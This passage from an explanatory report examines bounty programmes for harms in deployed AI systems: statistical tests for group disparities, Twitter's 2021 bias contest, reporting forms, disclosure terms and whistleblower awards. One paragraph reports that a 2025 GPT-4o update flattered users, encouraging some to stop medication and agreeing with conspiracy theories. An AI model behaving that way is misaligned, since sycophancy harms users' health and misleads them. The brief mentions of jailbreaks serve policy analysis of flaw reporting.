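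**Random re-review** sends a random sample of decisions to a second reviewer. If a corrupt reviewer approves 20 false reports and the sponsor rechecks 10% of all decisions, it has an 88% chance of rechecking at least one of them. With five false reports, the chance is 41%. The sample should include rejections, because a reviewer can also reject a valid report and pass it to a friend. Contributors may have to answer the same questions twice, and singling out new accounts or particular countries would put most of that burden on newcomers and poorer contributors, so the sponsor should choose reports at random.

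**Delayed payment** gives the sponsor time to notice linked accounts or copied reports before paying. A three-month delay may matter little to a contributor with savings, but someone who has to borrow $1,000 at 5% a month would pay $150 in interest. The sponsor could immediately pay small rewards and part of each large one, and add interest to the rest if its checks take longer than promised.

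## Paying for evidence of harm in deployed systems

A contributor can demonstrate a jailbreak in one conversation. But if a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applicants from one group twice as often as other applicants, no single rejection will reveal it, because each looks like an ordinary mistake. This is a *harmful deployment pattern*, meaning harm that shows across many uses of a system already in service. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, noting that many similar reports may establish a problem with a system even though one person's bad experience doesn't.

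Some patterns of harm come to light without a bounty. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it encouraged people to stop taking medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or shocking examples that people wanted to share. Complaints about a fault that affects a few thousand loan applicants won't spread like that, so a bounty is more useful there.

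The remedy may lie outside the model. Dai and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that writes up medical appointments and tends to make errors when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital could tell clinicians to check those entries by hand. Under Bugcrowd's standard terms, a report earns a reward only if it leads to a code or configuration change, so the person who reported the pattern would earn nothing for that remedy.

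### Proving that one group fares worse

Suppose a tool makes errors on 6% of cases from one group and 3% from another. The number of cases a contributor needs from each group to show the difference is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives 5% significance, which means that the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 745 cases per group.

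| Error rates in the two groups | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 6% | About 350 |
| 6% and 3% | About 745 |
| 0.6% and 0.3% | About 7,800 |
| 6% and 5% | About 8,150 |

If each case takes five minutes to check, checking the 1,490 cases for the original example would take 124 hours and cost $12,400 at $100 an hour. The contributor also has to find the cases. If one of the groups makes up 2% of the tool's users, she would need a random sample of about 37,000 users to get 745 members of that group.

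She can also mislead herself by comparing many groups. If she compares 20 groups with the rest and the tool treats them all equally, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% significance threshold among the 20 tests keeps that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of cases she needs per group from 745 to about 1,420. A sponsor should ask contributors how many groups they examined, just as it should ask for the discarded drafts of a contrived failure.

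Finding a real difference still doesn't establish its cause. An AI scribe might make more errors with older patients because they take more medicines. If the contributor can run the tool, she can submit the same case twice, changing only the patient's age. Otherwise, she has to compare older and younger patients with similar prescriptions, which takes more data.

### Finding a pattern without the operator's logs

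A bank knows how many people applied for loans and what happened to them, but outsiders usually know only about the people who complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a group's share of the complaints with its share of the people who use the system. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and 25% of complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

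The group may suffer more harm, or its members may be quicker to complain. If a group is over-represented by at least β, and files at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. In the researchers' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

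A bounty can undermine this reasoning by changing who complains. If the sponsor advertises through one community's organisations and its members become twice as likely as average to report each case of harm, b rises to 2. The community's rate of harm could then be below average even with the same over-representation of 1.75.

Complaints arrive one at a time, and an analyst who rechecks the figures after each one will eventually see a false alarm unless the test allows for it. One of the tests the researchers use works like a series of bets. The analyst starts each group with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets that the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. Each report multiplies the stake by

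1 + λ(x − βμ)

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose μ is 10%, β is 2 and λ is 0.5. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the stake stays the same on average. If it files 40%, the stake will typically reach $290 after around 80 reports. With 29 groups, flagging only those that reach $290 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 10%.

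The researchers applied this test and two others to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after covid vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold. The betting test with β set to 2 would have flagged them on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports.

This was easier than detecting most AI harms, because the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis and could estimate from government figures roughly who had received the vaccine. For a loan tool, only the bank may know how many applicants belong to each group. The bank could publish those totals without releasing anyone's records, and a sponsor that wants outsiders to find patterns should press operators to publish them.

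Bounty programmes usually pay only the first reporter, which makes no sense here. The 61st report of myocarditis was as useful to the test as the first, but a bounty programme would have closed it as a duplicate. Paying everyone who reports would attract invented complaints. It would be better to take reports of harm without paying for them and reward whoever assembles the evidence. People who were harmed need a remedy, such as a new decision on their loan, more than a bounty.

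Their reports also need protection, since they may contain medical notes, private conversations or details of someone's ethnicity. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* summarises a workshop on queer perspectives, which warned that a bias bounty could reveal participants' sexuality or gender identity against their will. A sponsor can reduce this risk by storing names separately from reports and withholding figures for very small groups. If a report says that the tool rejected three of the four transgender applicants in a small town, neighbours may be able to identify them.

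### Twitter's contest in 2021

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped pictures for previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own analysis confirmed that the software treated people unequally, and the company began to phase it out in May 2021. From 30 July to 6 August, it ran a contest to find further harms, open to anyone with a HackerOne account. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), contributors received the cropping code and the model behind it, which predicts where people will look first in a picture, so they could run their own tests without Twitter's logs.

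Contributors to Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty challenge had to submit working code and explain why the harm mattered. Unintentional harms, which occur with natural images, earned more points than harms that require a doctored image. Stereotyping, denigration and under-representation earned more than economic, psychological or reputational harm. The judges then adjusted the points for factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes writing the rubric as the hardest part, because it had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms the organisers hadn't thought of.

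| Award | Prize | What the entry showed |
|---|---|---|
| First place | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second place | $1,000 | It rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos |
| Third place | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalizable | $1,000 | Adding a border around a picture could prevent the cropping |

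The Next Web (2021) names Bogdan Kulynych as the first-place winner. He altered features of a face and compared the model's responses. This comparison is good evidence that those features caused the model's preference, but it doesn't show how often the software cropped real users out of their pictures.

An employee on Twitter's ethics team said at the awards ceremony that finding the biases that entrants found would have taken the team a year, according to Kayser-Bril in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. He calculates that the $7,000 in prizes was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and that roughly 25 of the 30 or more entrants earned nothing. He says a security bug, by contrast, earns over $10,000 on average. That seems high, since Google paid an average of $2,292 for high and critical flaws before it raised its rewards in 2024. But his explanation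 of the difference is plausible: customers and regulators punish companies for security breaches, while the people harmed by biased software are often not paying customers.

Kenway, François and colleagues examined the contest in a 2022 Algorithmic Justice League report, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, they criticized Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores or rewarding the users who first raised the problem. They also objected to giving more points for harms that affect more people, because this discourages contributors from looking for biases against small groups, such as transgender people. A sponsor could avoid this by also scoring the proportion of a group that is harmed. Twitter took little risk by running the contest, since it had already admitted the fault and begun to retire the software.

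### Few sponsors followed

Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* reports that the research firm Forrester predicted at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, a review of English-language material based on a search in November 2024, found five programmes, all run by American organisations. Twitter was still the only company it found that had run one on its own AI tool.

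| Organiser and year of launch | Who could take part | Prize money | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $7,000 | Find harms in the cropping software |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit, 2022 | No known restrictions | $16,000 | Build a model that labels artificial faces by skin tone, gender and age |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Members of the public in the US | $24,000 | Find bias in a chatbot's answers |
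| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Researchers it trusts | Varies | Find bias in customers' models |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, 2024 | Anyone, but one contest required a minimum age of 18 and a signed waiver | Up to $10,000 per contest | Varied, including finding gaps in test data and detecting extremist images |

None of the four public programmes required evidence that a real person had suffered harm, and two of them mostly asked contributors to build models or analyse data. The Defense Department's contest came closer. Its winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men. The department said contributors needed no coding experience. Most winners across the programmes still had quantitative backgrounds, so open entry alone doesn't bring in the people most likely to have experienced the harm.

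OpenAI had tried something broader in 2022 with its ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which asked partly for risks that could arise in ordinary use. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* reports that the contest drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. One researcher thought OpenAI's staff had learned nothing important from the entries, and blamed the contest's design. The researcher recommended that future contests ask for a portfolio of examples of one specific problem, which would come closer to proving a pattern.

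### Design choices for harm bounties

Kenway and colleagues set out the choices a bounty sponsor has to make, and some common choices work badly for harm. Most bounties accept reports only about organisations that have agreed to take part. A bank that suspects its software is unfair has little reason to agree, so a harm bounty may have to accept reports about unwilling organisations. Short contests also work badly, because a pattern of harm may appear only after months of use or when a new group of customers arrives. This favours a programme that stays open.

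The sponsor also chooses between closed-box access, where contributors use only what the public can, and open-box access, where they also get material such as code. Twitter's contest shows the value of open-box access. For a loan tool, the most useful extra might be a private copy to test with invented applicants, which would reveal unequal treatment without exposing customers' records.

Kenway and colleagues also recommend recruiting community advocates as well as programmers, and paying them fairly. They warn that an organisation needs staff and procedures to act on the reports it receives. A company's engineers can patch a security hole on their own, but fixing a biased loan tool may also involve lawyers, credit officers and a review of thousands of past decisions.

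*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* describes a scheme by Globus-Harris and colleagues in which contributors must also supply the repair. A contributor identifies a group on which a model does badly and submits a better model for that group. The sponsor tests the new model on data that contributors haven't seen and, if it works, adds it to the original. The reward can depend on the size of the group and the improvement. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 6% to 3%, the overall error rate falls by 0.3 percentage points. This makes judging simple, but it again favours large groups. The test also can't detect harm that the sponsor's data leaves out, such as the effect on people who never applied because they expected a rejection.

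### A shared form for reporting flaws

FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system by Longpre and colleagues, lets someone write one report and send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the rest of the form. If the flaw involves such material, the system accepts no report and directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

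Before building it, the researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They found that some terms were ambiguous and some questions lacked an "unknown" option, and the team corrected both problems.

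Experienced people could use the form in these trials and helped improve it, but the trials don't show how a rejected loan applicant would cope with it. The researchers consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and they have yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage.

FLARE-AI doesn't pay contributors. It also keeps no central store of reports, which protects privacy but makes patterns harder to find. If 80 people report the same unfair treatment to different recipients, there may be nobody who sees all 80 reports. An incident database could combine the reports because they share a standard format, but contributors would have to send it copies and someone would have to analyse them.

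### When a sponsor pays for evidence against itself

Suppose a contributor shows a bank that its software has wrongly rejected 1,000 applicants. If the bank accepts the finding, it owes her $10,000 and may have to spend $500 on reconsidering each application. It could save $510,000 by deciding that her evidence is too weak. This can affect the decision even if the bank's staff are honest, because they can always ask for a larger sample or suggest another explanation, and they control the data that would settle the question.

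A hired platform may not correct this bias. Kenway and colleagues argue that platforms depend on sponsors for income and tend to favour them, for example when deciding whether a report can become public. They add that sponsors typically have a right of non-disclosure. X (formerly Twitter) rejects a report to its security bounty if the contributor made the flaw public before the company closed the report.

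Critics can reasonably say that such terms buy silence. Rethink Priorities warns that a bounty with private submissions could discourage people who would have explored a model anyway from publishing what they find. In the bank's case, a confidential report would be a bargain at $10,000 even if the bank never fixed the software. If the confidentiality terms also covered rejected reports, the bank could keep her quiet without paying her. These arguments show that sponsors have a motive to suppress findings, but they don't show how often sponsors do it.

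### The case for private repair first

Software companies have a good reason to ask for secrecy, because attackers can use a published security hole until the company repairs it. The same is true of a jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons. The timing of disclosure is often negotiable. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, based on interviews with 13 managers of bounty programmes, lists agreeing a disclosure schedule with contributors as one of their regular tasks.

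This reason for secrecy is much weaker for most harmful patterns. A criminal gains little from learning that a loan tool rejects too many people from one group, but people in that group could use the information to appeal or apply elsewhere. Secrecy also does more harm the longer it lasts. If the tool handles 10,000 applications a month from the group and wrongly rejects an extra 3% of them, three months of secrecy means 900 more wrong rejections.

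A short private period can still be worthwhile because it lets the operator check the statistics before the contributor accuses it in public, and gives both sides time to remove anything that could identify victims. It also delays publication of patterns that people could exploit, such as a fraud filter that rarely stops one kind of transaction. The sponsor could ask for perhaps 30 days and require a specific reason for any extension. If the sponsor rejects the report, the contributor should be free to publish at once, provided that nothing published could identify victims. Twitter and the Bias Buccaneers both allowed contributors to publish after a set time without further approval. Smith (2022) reports in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* that Kenway and colleagues want programmes to guarantee some form of public disclosure.

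### Independent payment, legal protection and whistleblower awards

An independent body can pay for evidence without having a financial reason to reject it. Rethink Priorities proposes that an outside organisation or a government define dangerous behaviour, reward people who elicit it from publicly available models, and publish every submission it considers safe to release. It suggests rewards of up to $1 million and estimates that a trial would cost up to $500,000. The proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, but the same structure could work for bias in a public chatbot, which outsiders can test as often as they like.

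An independent body may not be able to obtain an operator's records, and if it depends on donors, it may prefer findings that attract attention. It can reduce that bias by publishing its standard of proof before it sees any evidence and by letting the operator respond. Rethink Priorities advises anyone running a contest on another developer's system to check the legal risks first.

Contributors face legal risks too. Someone who tests a bank's website with invented applicants may break its terms of use or even a computer-crime law. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to pursue people who do research in good faith. Piao and colleagues note that companies' disclosure policies can offer some protection like this, but a company's promise binds only that company. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime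 statute. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. It also concerns security research, so someone testing for discrimination can't be sure it covers her. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbour as essential and questions about researchers' liability as difficult.

Employees can often see records that outsiders can't, but they risk their jobs by revealing them. A whistleblower award can compensate for that risk. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. An award on $10 million would be at least $1 million, more than 140 times Twitter's whole prize fund. However, the company must have broken securities law. An employee might qualify by showing that a bank had misled investors about its software, but not by showing only that the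 software was unfair to applicants.

AI laws more often protect people who report harm than pay them. Dai and colleagues point to two articles of the EU's AI Act on reports by individuals. Article 85 lets people complain to the authorities about breaches of the Act, and Article 87 extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Neither article provides an award or helps if the operator has not broken the Act. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, protects certain employees of AI developers when they report catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a report of an unfair loan decision.

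An independent bounty with a safe harbour suits harms that outsiders can measure by testing a system. If the evidence exists only in the operator's records, a larger bounty won't help an outsider obtain it. Employees with whistleblower protection, or a regulator with the power to demand the records, are much more likely to expose it.
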